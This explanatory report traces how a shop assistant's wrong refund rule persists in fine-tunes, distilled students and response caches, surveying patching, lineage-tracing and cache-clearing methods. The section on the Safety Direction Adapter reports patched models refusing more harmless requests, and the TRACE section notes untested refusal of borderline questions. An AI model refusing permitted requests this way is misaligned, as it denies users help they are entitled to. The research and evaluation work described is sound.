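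Recycling a diff vector can also carry a flaw forward, because the vector contains everything that changed during fine-tuning, including any mistakes the model learned. If the old model learned the 60-day rule during fine-tuning, adding its vector to a new base will probably give the new model the same rule. Before reusing a vector, a developer needs to know whether the old model's flaws came from fine-tuning or were already in its base.

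### Matching models that were trained separately

Adding a correction directly to another model depends on the same position in both models doing the same job. This usually holds when one model started from the other, but not when developers have trained a new base from scratch.

A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which computes a number and passes it on. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Suppose one unit responds to refund questions and the unit beside it responds to delivery questions. If someone swaps the two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network gives the same answers, but its list of weights is in a different order. A correction written for the refund unit in the original order would alter the delivery unit instead.

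Re-basin is a way of reordering one model's units to match another's before transferring anything. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, developed a version for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Transformers group some of their units into attention heads, which work in parallel to pick out relevant parts of the input. If the reordering mixes units from different heads, the network no longer computes the same thing. The method therefore works in stages:

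1. Compare the heads in each layer of the two models using their singular values, numbers that summarise a table of weights and do not depend on the order of its rows or columns. Pair the heads so that the total difference is as small as possible.
2. Within each pair of heads, match individual units whose weights are most alike. Match the units in the ordinary layers in the same way.
3. Adjust the connections that skip over a layer, so that both sets of numbers arriving at the same point are in the same order.
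4. Apply the reordering to the changes from fine-tuning, and add these to the new model.

The procedure needs no training or data. The team tested it by moving task-specific fine-tuning between two image-recognition models, from one to the other, and measuring the change in accuracy in percentage points. The models had the same architecture but different pre-training data.

| Task | New model's accuracy | Plain addition | Addition after re-basin |
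|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 49.02% | −7.62 | +4.95 |
| House numbers | 45.97% | −22.00 | +3.64 |
| Traffic signs | 43.42% | −5.39 | +1.10 |
| Textures | 47.50% | −0.15 | +0.21 |

With re-basin, the changes modestly helped the new model instead of harming it. Simply adding the house-number changes also lowered the new model's score on a separate set of images by 16.45 points, compared with 0.48 after re-basin. But only a little of the original skill transferred. Fine-tuning had brought the old model's accuracy well above 95% on every task except textures, so reaching 54% on satellite images gave the new model roughly a tenth of the possible gain. The team improved on this by using ten labelled examples per category to adjust how strongly to apply the changes in each layer, which raised the gain on house numbers to 10.52 points.

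Rinaldi and colleagues also tested text classifiers, whose accuracy rose by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but they did not test models that generate text. A correction that transfers only partly may leave a flaw in place. Re-basin might help an owner who is moving to a separately trained base, but there is not yet good reason to rely on it to remove a flaw.

### Patches made once for many copies

Some owners cannot subtract one base model from another because they do not have both versions or do not know which one their model came from. Anyone who deploys a stranger's fine-tune has the same problem, and tracing its lineage may take considerable work. Researchers have therefore designed patches that push a model towards safer behaviour without comparing its base before and after the correction.

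*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a learned prefix that a vendor can distribute much like a software update. A model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it, and the prefix consists of 50 extra lists placed before those for the user's text. The prefix works like an instruction prompt, except that training chooses its numbers directly and they need not correspond to any words.

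The vendor needs answers from a safer reference model, but not its weights. It first trains the prefix to make the flawed model reproduce those answers, then trains the prefix on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the safe one relative to the flawed model's own. The flawed model's weights never change. For Llama-2-7B, the prefix adds about 200,000 parameters, or 0.003% of the model's size, and makes the model 2.5% slower.

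In one test, the researchers generated 25 answers to each prompt likely to provoke offensive text and recorded the most toxic. The average of these highest toxicity scores fell from 0.84 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate comparison, the prefix reduced toxicity by 69% and an adapter with 200 times as many parameters reduced it by 73%, but the adapter made the model 24% slower. Scores for general knowledge changed little.

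The prefix also suits quantised copies because it does not change the rounded weights. In tests on three 4-bit models, it reduced harmful answers to about the level of the safer reference model. But like an instruction prompt, it protects only conversations that include it. The researchers trained each prefix for the model that would use it, so their results do not show that a prefix made for a base model would work on all its fine-tunes.

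Combining prefixes is difficult. A prefix against toxicity reduced the toxic rate on Llama-2-7B from 100% to 43%, but averaging it with a prefix against gender bias returned the rate to 100%. Training a second prefix to go alongside the first left the rate at 83%, even though the training data included examples of both problems. The best compromise, continuing to train the first prefix on both problems, gave 58%. A vendor that issues a new patch every month can't assume that earlier patches will keep working.

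### Learning a patch from simulated damage

*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a patch for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data. These companies know the base model but can't predict what customers will upload or how long they will train.

Earlier methods often make a deliberately unsafe version of the base model and subtract its weights from the original's to get a "safety vector". The company then adds this vector to each customer's model at a strength it has to choose. For a model fine-tuned on harmful data, raising the strength in one such method, RESTA, increased the share of safe answers from 10.5% to 74.4%. The same setting reduced another model's accuracy at summarising conversations from 50.4% to 6.3%.

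TRACE makes a better patch before any customer arrives. It alternates between two steps:

- It trains the base model on a batch of harmful examples and a batch of ordinary tasks, with the patch switched off. This simulates what customers might do.
- It freezes the model, switches the patch on, and trains only the patch. The examples teach it to refuse harmful requests and still complete ordinary tasks.

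The model becomes increasingly damaged as these steps repeat, and the patch has to work at every stage. The finished patch is an adapter that the company adds unchanged to any fine-tune of the same base model. Li and colleagues report that adding it takes about half a second per customer.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B on each of three harmful datasets produced six models that gave safe answers to only 2% to 18% of harmful requests. With the TRACE patch, all six gave safe answers to 100%. When the training data mixed harmful examples with a useful task, the patched models gave safe answers 94% to 100% of the time, and their accuracy on the task changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. A rival method, SafeDelta, made models just as safe on mixed data, but it reduced one Llama model's accuracy at school maths from 40% to 2%.

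These results are impressive, but the safety test contained only harmful requests, so a patch that made the model refuse anything faintly suspicious would do equally well on it. The patched model does not refuse everything, since the task scores show it can still summarise conversations and solve maths problems, but how it would answer a nurse asking about a fatal dose is untested. Li and colleagues leave such borderline cases, and attackers who adapt to the patch, to future work.

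### Strengthening a safety signal without training

Han and Takahashi did measure unnecessary refusals. Their Safety Direction Adapter requires no training, only an official instruction-tuned model from the same family. They give that model harmful and harmless prompts and record its internal numbers just before it answers. Subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction, v, which they scale to length 1. The patch then changes selected weight matrices W by

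ΔW = λv(vᵀW).

To see the effect, suppose a layer receives the input x. Its output along the safety direction was vᵀWx, and after the patch it is

vᵀ(W + ΔW)x = (1 + λ)vᵀWx,

because vᵀv = 1. With λ = 0.2, a signal of 5 becomes 6, while everything at right angles to v stays the same. The idea is to amplify whatever remains in a fine-tune of the signal that distinguishes harmful requests. For the smaller models, finding the directions took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor.

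Han and Takahashi applied one patch per family to the public models they had compared with the official versions. They also tested four derivatives of each of two larger models. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. A high score for harmless requests means the model rarely refuses them.

| Family | Safety | Resisting cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability | Average |
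|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.9 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 | 36.1 → 38.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.7 → 68.2 | 60.1 → 69.0 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 | 43.3 → 46.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0 → 67.2 | 66.6 → 70.5 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 | 46.7 → 47.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 | 50.8 → 50.5 |

In all four families, safety improved and the models refused more requests for help with cyberattacks, but they also refused harmless requests more often. For the largest model, these extra refusals and a loss of general ability cancelled out the gains. Three of the Llama-3.2-1B fine-tunes scored 1.1 to 2.0 points lower overall with the patch than without it, which the averages do not show.

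The choice of harmless prompts explains part of the performance loss. The standard patch used prompts that models often refuse by mistake and tests of general ability, so subtracting their average may have pushed the model away from answering such prompts well. When the researchers used everyday instructions instead, one of the three models that had got worse gained 0.5 points overall rather than losing 1.8.

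On the eight small Llama models, RESTA raised the average score by the same 2.3 points. It improved safety less (5.9 points compared with 8.5) but slightly reduced unnecessary refusals. Neither method was clearly better, and the scores are uncertain because the three language models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them. Using only one judge could even reverse whether a patch appeared to help. Han and Takahashi therefore rely only on the direction of the differences, not their exact size.

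### Choosing a patch for a particular flaw

The three patches differ most in what is needed to make them. Their safety figures can't be used to rank them because the tests used different models and measures.

| | Learned prefix | TRACE | Safety Direction Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker needs | Answers from a safer model | The base's weights, harmful examples and ordinary tasks | An official model from the same family, harmful and harmless prompts |
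| Training | 1.7 hours in one test | Once per base | None |
| Reuse on other fine-tunes | Not shown | Yes, with the same base | Yes, within the family, with some failures |
| Safety result | Toxicity down 69% | 94% to 100% safe answers | Safety score up 1.3 to 8.5 points |
| Effect on usefulness | Little change in general knowledge | Task accuracy within 1.7 points | More refusals of harmless requests |

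None of these experiments tried to correct a single fact or rule. TRACE and the Safety Direction Adapter make models more likely to refuse harmful requests, but a question about returning a kettle is not harmful. Either patch could raise the partner's safety score while its assistant kept telling customers they had 60 days. The learned prefix is more promising, because the shop's corrected assistant could serve as the reference model. But if the only flaw is one wrong number, an instruction prompt that states the correct number is simpler and easier to check.

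Adding the shop's correction is the most specific remedy, but it isn't always possible. If the partner has removed layers or changed their size, the two sets of weights no longer correspond. A new tokenizer, the program that divides text into the pieces a model reads, causes a less visible problem. Each piece has its own row of weights, so after the partner adds French vocabulary, a row that once represented "refund" may represent something else. The partner would have to match the rows by the text they represent before adding the correction.

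The fine-tuning may also have changed the same weights as the correction. In the two-weight example, the correction lowers the first weight from 1.0 to 0.7. If the partner had already noticed the refund error and lowered that weight to 0.7 in its own training, adding the correction would lower it again, to 0.4. The assistant might then give a different wrong period or start refusing refund questions. The partner should test its model before and after adding the correction, in French as well as English, and include questions that it already answered correctly.

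## Finding the models derived from a flawed one

A developer can repair derived models, or warn people about them, only if it knows they exist. The shop knows about its phone app and its French partner because it dealt with them directly. It may not know about a quantised copy that a stranger made from the partner's model, or a student model that a competitor trained on answers collected from the shop's website. To find such models, the shop can start with the origins that model owners declare, but it also needs ways to find models whose owners don't declare their origins.

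### What model owners declare

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can declare the base model they made it from and the method they used, such as fine-tuning, quantisation or merging. The site joins these declarations into a family tree. To list the descendants of a flawed model, a developer looks up every model declared as based on it, then every model declared as based on one of those, and so on.

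If a publisher doesn't name the model that its own was derived from, a search starting from the original misses the publisher's model and everything derived from it. Suppose the shop has published its assistant's weights, and the partner publishes its French model without naming a base. Three other firms then publish quantised copies that correctly name the partner's model. A search that starts from the shop's model finds none of these four models.

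Model metadata is often incomplete. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that uploaders had left more than half of the licence and method fields empty. Completed fields can also be wrong. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that uploaders are not required to name a parent model and that the site has no way to verify the one they name. Errors can be accidental, as when an uploader enters the wrong model or re-uploads another person's model without its history.

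The chains of derived models are also getting longer. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) describe a new layer of intermediaries who quantise, fine-tune and repackage well-known models for end users. The site's records often lacked details such as a model's origin, so the team paid trained annotators to fill them in for 2,875 of the most downloaded models.

Software can fill some gaps with less effort. Ajibode and colleagues trained classifiers on each model's tags and on the names of the settings in its configuration file, which a program needs to load the model. A quantised copy, for example, usually has quantisation settings that its parent lacks. Using the classifiers to predict missing entries raised the number of family chains with a known method at each step from 31,795 to 131,788. Knowing the method helps a developer choose a remedy, since an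 adapter and a merged model need different repairs. But the classifiers predict how someone made a model, not which parent it came from, so they would not reconnect the partner's model to the shop's.

### Testing a suspected copy

If the weights of the flawed model and the suspected derivative are both public, an investigator can compare them directly. Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small family trees of models and found that linking models by the distance between their weights identified every parent-child pair, but not which model was the parent. A company that uses a copy in its own product may offer access only through an API, so the investigator can examine only the model's answers.

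Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for this situation. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's habits in place, so a fine-tune tends to agree with its parent more often than with unrelated models. The investigator needs access to the suspect, the possible parent and several control models, which have similar abilities to the parent but are not the suspect's ancestors. The test works as follows:

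1. Choose short random prompts that are hard to predict. "To be or not to" is useless, because almost every model continues it in the same way.
2. Record the first word or word fragment that each model produces.
3. Count how often the suspect agrees with the possible parent, and how often it agrees with each control.
4. Check whether its agreement with the parent exceeds its agreement with every control by more than chance would explain.

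Suppose the shop suspects that a reseller's chatbot is an undeclared copy of its assistant. Over 1,000 prompts, the chatbot agrees with the assistant 620 times and with the closest control 540 times. The difference is 0.62 − 0.54 = 0.08. If the two counts came from independent samples, the standard error of this difference would be

√(0.62 × 0.38/1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46/1,000) ≈ 0.022.

The difference is therefore about 3.6 standard errors. If the true rates of agreement were equal, chance would produce a lead this large about once in 7,000 tests.

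Both counts use the same prompts, so the samples are not really independent. The standard error of the difference depends on how often only one of the two models agrees with the chatbot. If both agree with it on 460 prompts, the assistant alone agrees on 160 and the control alone on 80, which makes the difference about 5.2 standard errors. With very little overlap, the difference could be as low as 2.8 standard errors.

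Testing more controls raises the chance of at least one false positive. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, that chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction to keep this overall risk at 5% or less. For each control, they calculate a p-value, the probability of a lead at least as large if there were no real difference, and then sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten controls, the smallest must be no more than 0.05/10, the next no more than 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. They report a link only if every p-value meets its limit.

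The closest control always gives the largest p-value. In the example it is about 0.00014, so all ten values are below the strictest limit of 0.005. The correction matters more when the result is close. If the chatbot had agreed with the assistant only 580 times, the p-value for a control at 540 would be 0.036. The test would pass if only one control came that close. If two controls reached 540, the second-largest p-value would also be 0.036, above its limit of 0.025, and the test would fail.

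Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 public models. When it had to pick the parent from all the candidates using 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the links it reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real links. When the investigator already had one parent in mind, almost every reported link was correct. A developer tracing copies of its own model already knows which parent to check for, and it can reuse the answers from that model and the controls for every suspect. Choosing prompts on which the known models disagree most reduced the number needed from 3,000 to 500.

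Using more prompts revealed more of the real links but also produced more false ones. A larger sample picks up slight similarities, some of which come from similar training data or a shared purpose. Poorly chosen controls were a bigger problem. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the links identified in the more varied of the two collections of models were real. Two medical chatbots may agree because they are both medical, so the controls for a medical model should include other medical models.

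If the shop built its assistant on a public base model, other fine-tunes of that base will also resemble the assistant, even though they never had its flaw. The shop should therefore check whether the reseller's chatbot's answers match those of the shop's assistant more often than those of the base model.

False alarms would also be more common in a search of a whole site than in these trials, because most of the models in the trials had a parent among the candidates. Suppose an investigator tests 100,000 models, of which 100 descend from the flawed one. Even if the test wrongly flags only one unrelated model in 1,000, it will produce about 100 false alarms alongside the 80 or 90 real descendants it finds. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin. Extensive retraining, or noise deliberately added to its answers, could defeat the test.

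### Comparing hundreds of models at once

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, developed a way to survey many models without starting from a particular suspect. They summarise each model's behaviour as a list of numbers, which they call its DNA, and measure the distance between these lists:

1. Give every model the same 600 questions, 100 from each of six public test sets.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding.
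3. Join a model's 600 embeddings into one very long list.
4. Multiply this list by a fixed table of random numbers to produce a much shorter one.

The last step sounds destructive, but it roughly preserves distances. If d is the distance between two models' behaviour and D the distance between their DNA, the method aims for

c₁d ≤ D ≤ c₂d,

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Models that behave alike then have similar DNA, and models that behave differently do not. A result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random multiplication can achieve this with high probability for any finite set of models. The length required grows only with the logarithm of their number, so going from 300 models to 90,000 would about double it. The theory defines behaviour over every possible input, however, and the 600 questions are only a sample.

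The team applied the method to 305 models. Hugging Face's family tree documented only 83 related pairs among them, and the team added 83 random pairs that it assumed were unrelated. It trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The classifier was right about 92% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing that models from the same organisation are related. Questions made of random words worked just as well. But each test used only about 33 pairs, and two models chosen at random are usually easy to tell apart. Distinguishing a copy of the shop's assistant from another fine-tune of the same base would be harder.

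The method can narrow down which model another was derived from when the declaration is incomplete. The makers of Vicuna and Orca 2 state that they fine-tuned Llama, but not which version. Vicuna's DNA fell among the base Llama models and Orca 2's among the Llama chat models. Anyone adding a weight patch to either would need to know the version, though they should confirm it by comparing weights.

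The distance between two models' DNA is a poor guide to how much training separates them. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on 10 maths examples moved its DNA by 0.69, and using 10,000 examples moved it by only 0.80.

Wu and colleagues also used the distances to build a tree with neighbour-joining, a method from biology. The method repeatedly joins two models, or groups of models, that are close to each other relative to their distance from the rest. The tree roughly follows the order in which developers released the main model families. But neighbour-joining puts every model at the tip of a branch, so it never shows one model as the parent of another. It also can't show that a merged model has two or more parents.

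### Working out which model came first

A flaw passes from a parent model to its children, so it matters which model was derived from which. If the reseller's chatbot resembles the shop's assistant, the chatbot may be a copy of the assistant, or both may come from a third model.

Ogawa and colleagues infer which model was derived from which using what each model has learned. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and models derived from it tend to keep some of that increase. The method, TRACE-Edge (unrelated to the safety patch called TRACE), requires the probabilities each model assigns to chosen texts, the original pre-trained model, and examples of every task used for fine-tuning in the family.

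For every possible parent and child, the method calculates the average change in log-probability on each task. A real child should differ from its parent on only one task, the one used to make it. The score is therefore

score = largest gain − max(second-largest gain, size of the largest loss).

Suppose someone trains a base model on maths to make model A, then trains A on French to make model B. The maths training raises the log-probability of maths examples by 0.5, and the French training raises the log-probability of French examples by 0.4.

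| Possible parent → child | Change on maths | Change on French | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → A | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A → B | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| Base → B | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0.1 |
| B → A | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The method chooses the tree with the highest total score. The true tree, in which A comes from the base and B comes from A, scores 0.9. A tree in which both models come directly from the base scores 0.6, and one in which A comes from B scores −0.3.

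The team tested the method on its 25 trees, each with seven or nine models. With the original training examples, it identified the right parent for 74% of the models. With similar examples that the models had not trained on, this fell to 55.8%, compared with 50.7% for a tree based on how often the models' next words agreed. Assuming that every model came directly from the base was right for 31.7% of the models. In the trees with the largest base model, the method was right only 23.3% of the time on unseen examples, worse than this assumption.

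Outside investigators rarely have the training data for someone else's model, so the lower figures are more realistic. The method also assumes that every model in the family is available and that none have been merged. It is better suited to a company checking its own contractor's work than to a search for unknown copies. In such a search, release dates may be easier evidence of which model was derived from which.

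### Tracing a student to its teacher

Student models are harder to trace than fine-tunes because they don't have to share any weights with their teacher. A competitor could train a Qwen model on the shop's answers, and most of that model's behaviour would still come from Qwen. On Wu and colleagues' map, Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek's answers appear near other Qwen models. A test designed to find the source of a model's weights may therefore identify the student's base model but not its teacher.

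The teacher's influence may show more clearly in sentence structure than in vocabulary. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught You That?* that shared word sequences did not reliably identify a student's teacher, but students reproduced the patterns of parts of speech their teacher tended to use, such as an article followed by an adjective and a noun.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier version of itself. They give both versions answers written by each possible teacher and calculate

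score = student's average log-probability − earlier version's average log-probability.

The subtraction is necessary because some teachers write text that is easy for any model to predict. Suppose a student gives teacher A's answers an average log-probability of −1.0 and teacher B's −0.8, while the earlier version gave them −1.6 and −0.9. The student has gained 0.6 on A's answers and only 0.1 on B's, so A is the more likely teacher, even though the student gives B's answers a higher probability.

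In controlled tests with four possible teachers, the method identified the right one for all 19 students. It also identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. These tests used R1's full reasoning as well as its final answers. With the final answers alone, accuracy fell to zero. This is a serious limitation because some commercial models don't show their reasoning.

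It is harder to decide whether any candidate was the teacher at all. The investigator has to choose how far ahead the best candidate must be to count as the teacher, and a margin that suits one teacher may not suit another. The chosen margins gave the right decision in 83% of cases when the student was new but its teacher had appeared in earlier tests, and in 61% when both were new.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes SCOUT, a way to identify a student model's teacher without probabilities or an earlier version of the student. SCOUT replaces the words in each answer with their parts of speech and counts sequences of three to five. It averages these counts into a profile for each possible teacher and ignores the 15% of patterns that vary least between teachers. It then measures how close the student is to each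 profile, adjusting for teachers whose writing resembles everyone's. If no candidate is clearly closest, the investigator can withhold a verdict.

The team tested SCOUT on 12 public models that various groups had made by further training two students of DeepSeek-R1. Ten of the 12 had seen no more of R1's answers during that training. SCOUT picked R1 from ten candidates for all 12, using either maths or conversation, and did not pick R1 for the two base models from which the students were made. Rawat and colleagues' method did equally well on maths when it could compare against the original base, but it identified R1 for only 3 of the 12 when it had to compare against the already distilled student.

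SCOUT can identify a teacher only if the investigator included it among the candidates, and it is less reliable when the candidates are closely related. The shop's assistant probably wrote in much the same style before and after its correction, so SCOUT is unlikely to show which version taught the competitor's student. Further SFT can also hide an earlier teacher, and Jang and colleagues warn that failing to detect a teacher does not prove that it wasn't used.

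A developer can watermark its model's answers by adding a hidden statistical pattern to the word choices, which can be detected with a secret key. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a test on 1,200 students of a watermarked teacher, covering 24 model designs. In one setting, its method detected 45% of them at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.3% for an existing method. In another test, with one student design and four teachers, it detected 96% to 100% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A developer might use a new key for each version of its model to tell students of the flawed version from students of the corrected one. But it can't add a watermark to answers that people have already collected.

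### Asking a model who made it

A model's statement about its maker is weak evidence of which model it was derived from. In an informal experiment in July 2026, researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models. They removed examples that mentioned AI models or companies and fine-tuned open models on the rest. They then asked each model 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

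Many of the models named their teacher's maker. OLMo-3-32B, which had only been pre-trained beforehand, identified itself as GPT in 70.5% of responses after learning from GPT-4o and as Claude in 52.8% after learning from Claude Sonnet 4. But it also identified itself as GPT in 45.5% of responses after training on answers written by people, up from 25.6% before any fine-tuning. An investigator who relied on those responses would wrongly conclude that the model had learned from GPT.

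The likely explanation is that pre-training data now contains a lot of text written by well-known AI models, often alongside their names. A model can learn to associate a style with a name, then use that name when fine-tuning gives it the style. When the researchers tested this by rewriting Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English, nearly all of the effect disappeared in two of the three models. In Arthur Conmy's experiment, by contrast, removing the names did stop the student from calling itself Gemma, perhaps because Gemma appears less often in pre-training data, though neither experiment tested this.

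The name a student gives is also a poor guide to its exact teacher. The students usually named an older and more famous model from the teacher's family, and OLMo's answers changed little when it learned from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. A model that gives the right name may still have been distilled, because a developer can train a student to name its own maker. Some models that already had such assistant training hardly changed their answers about identity after distillation. The researchers ran each version of the experiment only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

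### Testing each candidate for the flaw

A model derived from a flawed one may not have the flaw, because training on another model's answers can pass on some behaviours and not others. In the same experiment, a Qwen model trained on Claude's answers identified itself as Claude in 40.3% of responses, but on sensitive questions about China it still gave the Chinese government's position much more often than Claude did. In all five of its answers about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China, while Claude hedged every time.

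For a simple flaw, testing for the behaviour before tracing ancestry may be quicker. If the shop can use the reseller's chatbot, the shop can ask it about refunds without knowing where it came from. Ancestry is more useful when the flaw is rare or hard to provoke, because it shows which models are worth testing at length. It also helps show whether a weight patch is possible.

The number of questions needed depends on how often the flaw appears. Suppose a copy gives the wrong refund rule in 1% of its answers. The probability that n independent answers are all correct is 0.99ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing one wrong answer, the tester needs

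1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95,

which means

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The test therefore needs 299 trials. With only 100, the chance of finding the flaw is 63%. The test would need 29 trials if the failure rate were 10%, and 2,995 if it were 0.1%.

A run of 299 correct answers makes a failure rate of 1% or more unlikely, but the flaw could remain at a lower rate. At 0.5%, a chatbot that answers 10,000 refund questions a day would still give about 50 customers the wrong rule. The calculation assumes that the tester recognises every wrong answer. If a grading program catches only 80% of them, a 1% failure rate would be measured as 0.8%, and the test would need 373 trials instead of 299.

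The trials must also be independent. Suppose one in every 100 wordings of a question triggers the flaw, and does so every time. A tester who tries 30 randomly chosen wordings ten times each gets 300 answers but only 30 independent trials, and has a 26% chance of finding the flaw. It is better to try 299 different wordings, each in a new conversation. They should reflect the ways customers ask, and some should use the format of the flawed training data.

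Catching every flawed copy takes more trials per copy when there are many to test. If 50 copies all have a 1% failure rate and the shop gives each 299 trials, it should expect to miss two or three of them. To have at least a 95% chance of catching all 50, it can limit the chance of missing each copy to 0.05/50, or 0.1%, which takes 688 trials per copy.

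## Cached answers and cached computations

The shop's website still shows customers "60 days" on Friday because it returns an answer stored before Monday's correction. A test that sends questions straight to the corrected model can't detect this, so the shop must also test through the website. Serving software also stores some of a model's intermediate computations, which can affect new answers even after the operator loads new weights.

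### How one stored answer reaches many questions

An exact-match cache returns a stored answer only when the new request is identical to an earlier one, so a single extra word sends the question to the model. A semantic cache also matches questions with different wording. Iyengar, Kompella and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models*, describe how this works:

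1. An embedding model turns the new request into a list of numbers.
2. The cache compares this list with those of the stored requests.
3. If the nearest stored request is more similar than a set threshold, the cache returns its answer without calling the model.
4. Otherwise the model answers, and the cache can store the new question and answer.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The shop's cache has stored "How long do I have to return a kettle?" as (0.8, 0.6), with the answer "60 days". A customer asks "What is your refund period?", which becomes (0.6, 0.8). Both lists have length 1, so their cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries:

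0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

With a threshold of 0.9, the customer gets the old answer. "Where is my parcel?", at (0, 1), scores 0.6, so it goes to the model. The cache returns the one flawed answer for every question similar enough to meet the threshold.

A cache can also return a stored answer that does not fit the question. In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) collected 20 pairs of questions about different things that embeddings tend to confuse. Questions about the prices of an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 16 Pro had a similarity score of 0.95. All 20 pairs passed their cache's threshold of 0.40, and 11 would still have passed at 0.9. A filter that compared the names in the two questions blocked 15 of the 20 pairs.

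Iyengar and colleagues argue that the threshold should vary. Their system lowers it when the model is expensive, slow or hard to reach, so that the cache answers more questions. If the shop takes its flawed assistant offline for repair, such a cache would serve more stored answers, including flawed ones. The system can also raise the threshold when users are dissatisfied, but a customer told that she has 60 days to return a kettle is unlikely to complain.

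A cache can turn an occasional error into a constant one. If the assistant gives the wrong rule 1% of the time and the cache stores one of those answers, everyone who asks a similar question gets the wrong rule until the entry is removed. Caching can also improve accuracy when the stored answer is right. In *MemBoost* (Köster, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small model reused answers that a larger model had written. On the most repetitive stream of business questions, the combination scored 87.4%, compared with 85.0% for the larger model alone. Köster and colleagues attribute the gain to reusing correct answers, which avoids the risk of a new mistake.

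### New answers made from old ones

Iyengar and colleagues' cache can also combine several stored answers. Each stored question has to pass a lower similarity threshold than usual, and the sum of their similarities has to pass a higher one. Suppose these thresholds are 0.6 and 1.3, and a customer asks how long she has to return a kettle and how to print the label. A stored question about the refund period scores 0.75, and another about labels scores 0.70. Neither would pass the ordinary threshold of 0.9, but their scores add up to 1.45, so the cache joins or summarises the two answers.

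The cache can then store the result as a new entry. If the answer about refunds was wrong, the new entry is wrong too, and it may expire later than the one it came from. Suppose entries last seven days and the cache composes this answer on Thursday, three days after the correction. The error can then stay in the cache until the following Thursday, and another composed answer could extend it again. A summary may also reword "60 days" as "two months", so a search for the original phrase would miss it.

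To prevent this, the software can give each composed entry the earliest expiry date and the oldest model version among its sources. *MemBoost* avoids the problem by writing only the larger model's new answers to the store, not those the small model puts together from memory.

### How many flawed answers follow a correction

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day and answers 40% of them from its cache. If 0.5% of those answers are flawed, then at the moment of the correction it is serving

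1,000,000 × 0.40 × 0.005 = 2,000 flawed answers a day.

Each entry expires seven days after the model wrote it, and the corrected model writes its replacement. If the entries' ages are evenly spread between zero and seven days, and customers use old and new entries equally, a fraction 1 − t/7 of the flawed ones remains after t days. The daily number falls in a straight line from 2,000 to zero, so the total is the area of a triangle:

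½ × 7 × 2,000 = 7,000.

An operator who clears the cache after t days will have served 2,000 × (t − t²/14) flawed answers, or about 1,860 after one day and 4,710 after three. Clearing the cache after one day therefore prevents nearly three-quarters of the flawed answers it would otherwise serve.

The limit of seven days disappears if each use renews an entry's lifetime. Suppose customers ask for an entry at random, on average λ times a day, and the cache deletes it after T days without a request. Its expected life, counted from its last use before the correction, is

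(e^(λT) − 1)/λ days.

With T = 7, an entry that customers request once a week lasts about 12 more days, and one that they request once a day lasts about 1,096 days, or three years. Popular entries supply most cached answers, so if the flawed ones are popular, the service goes on giving nearly 2,000 flawed answers a day, or about 60,000 a month. A maximum age counted from the day the model wrote the answer restores the limit.

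### Ways to clear a response cache

An operator doesn't have to wait for entries to expire. The table uses the same example to compare five remedies.

| Remedy | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt version in the key | All old entries become unusable at every release, including correct ones | Changes that the version number does not record, such as a deleted help article |
| Separate namespace for each version | The same, plus storage until someone deletes the old namespace | Servers still set to use the old namespace |
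| Full purge | Up to 400,000 extra model calls a day at first | Copies in other caches, and answers that old servers write after the purge |
| Selective deletion | A search, and model calls to replace what it deletes | Flawed answers in unexpected words |
| Revalidation | A check of each entry before its next use | Errors that the checker does not recognise |

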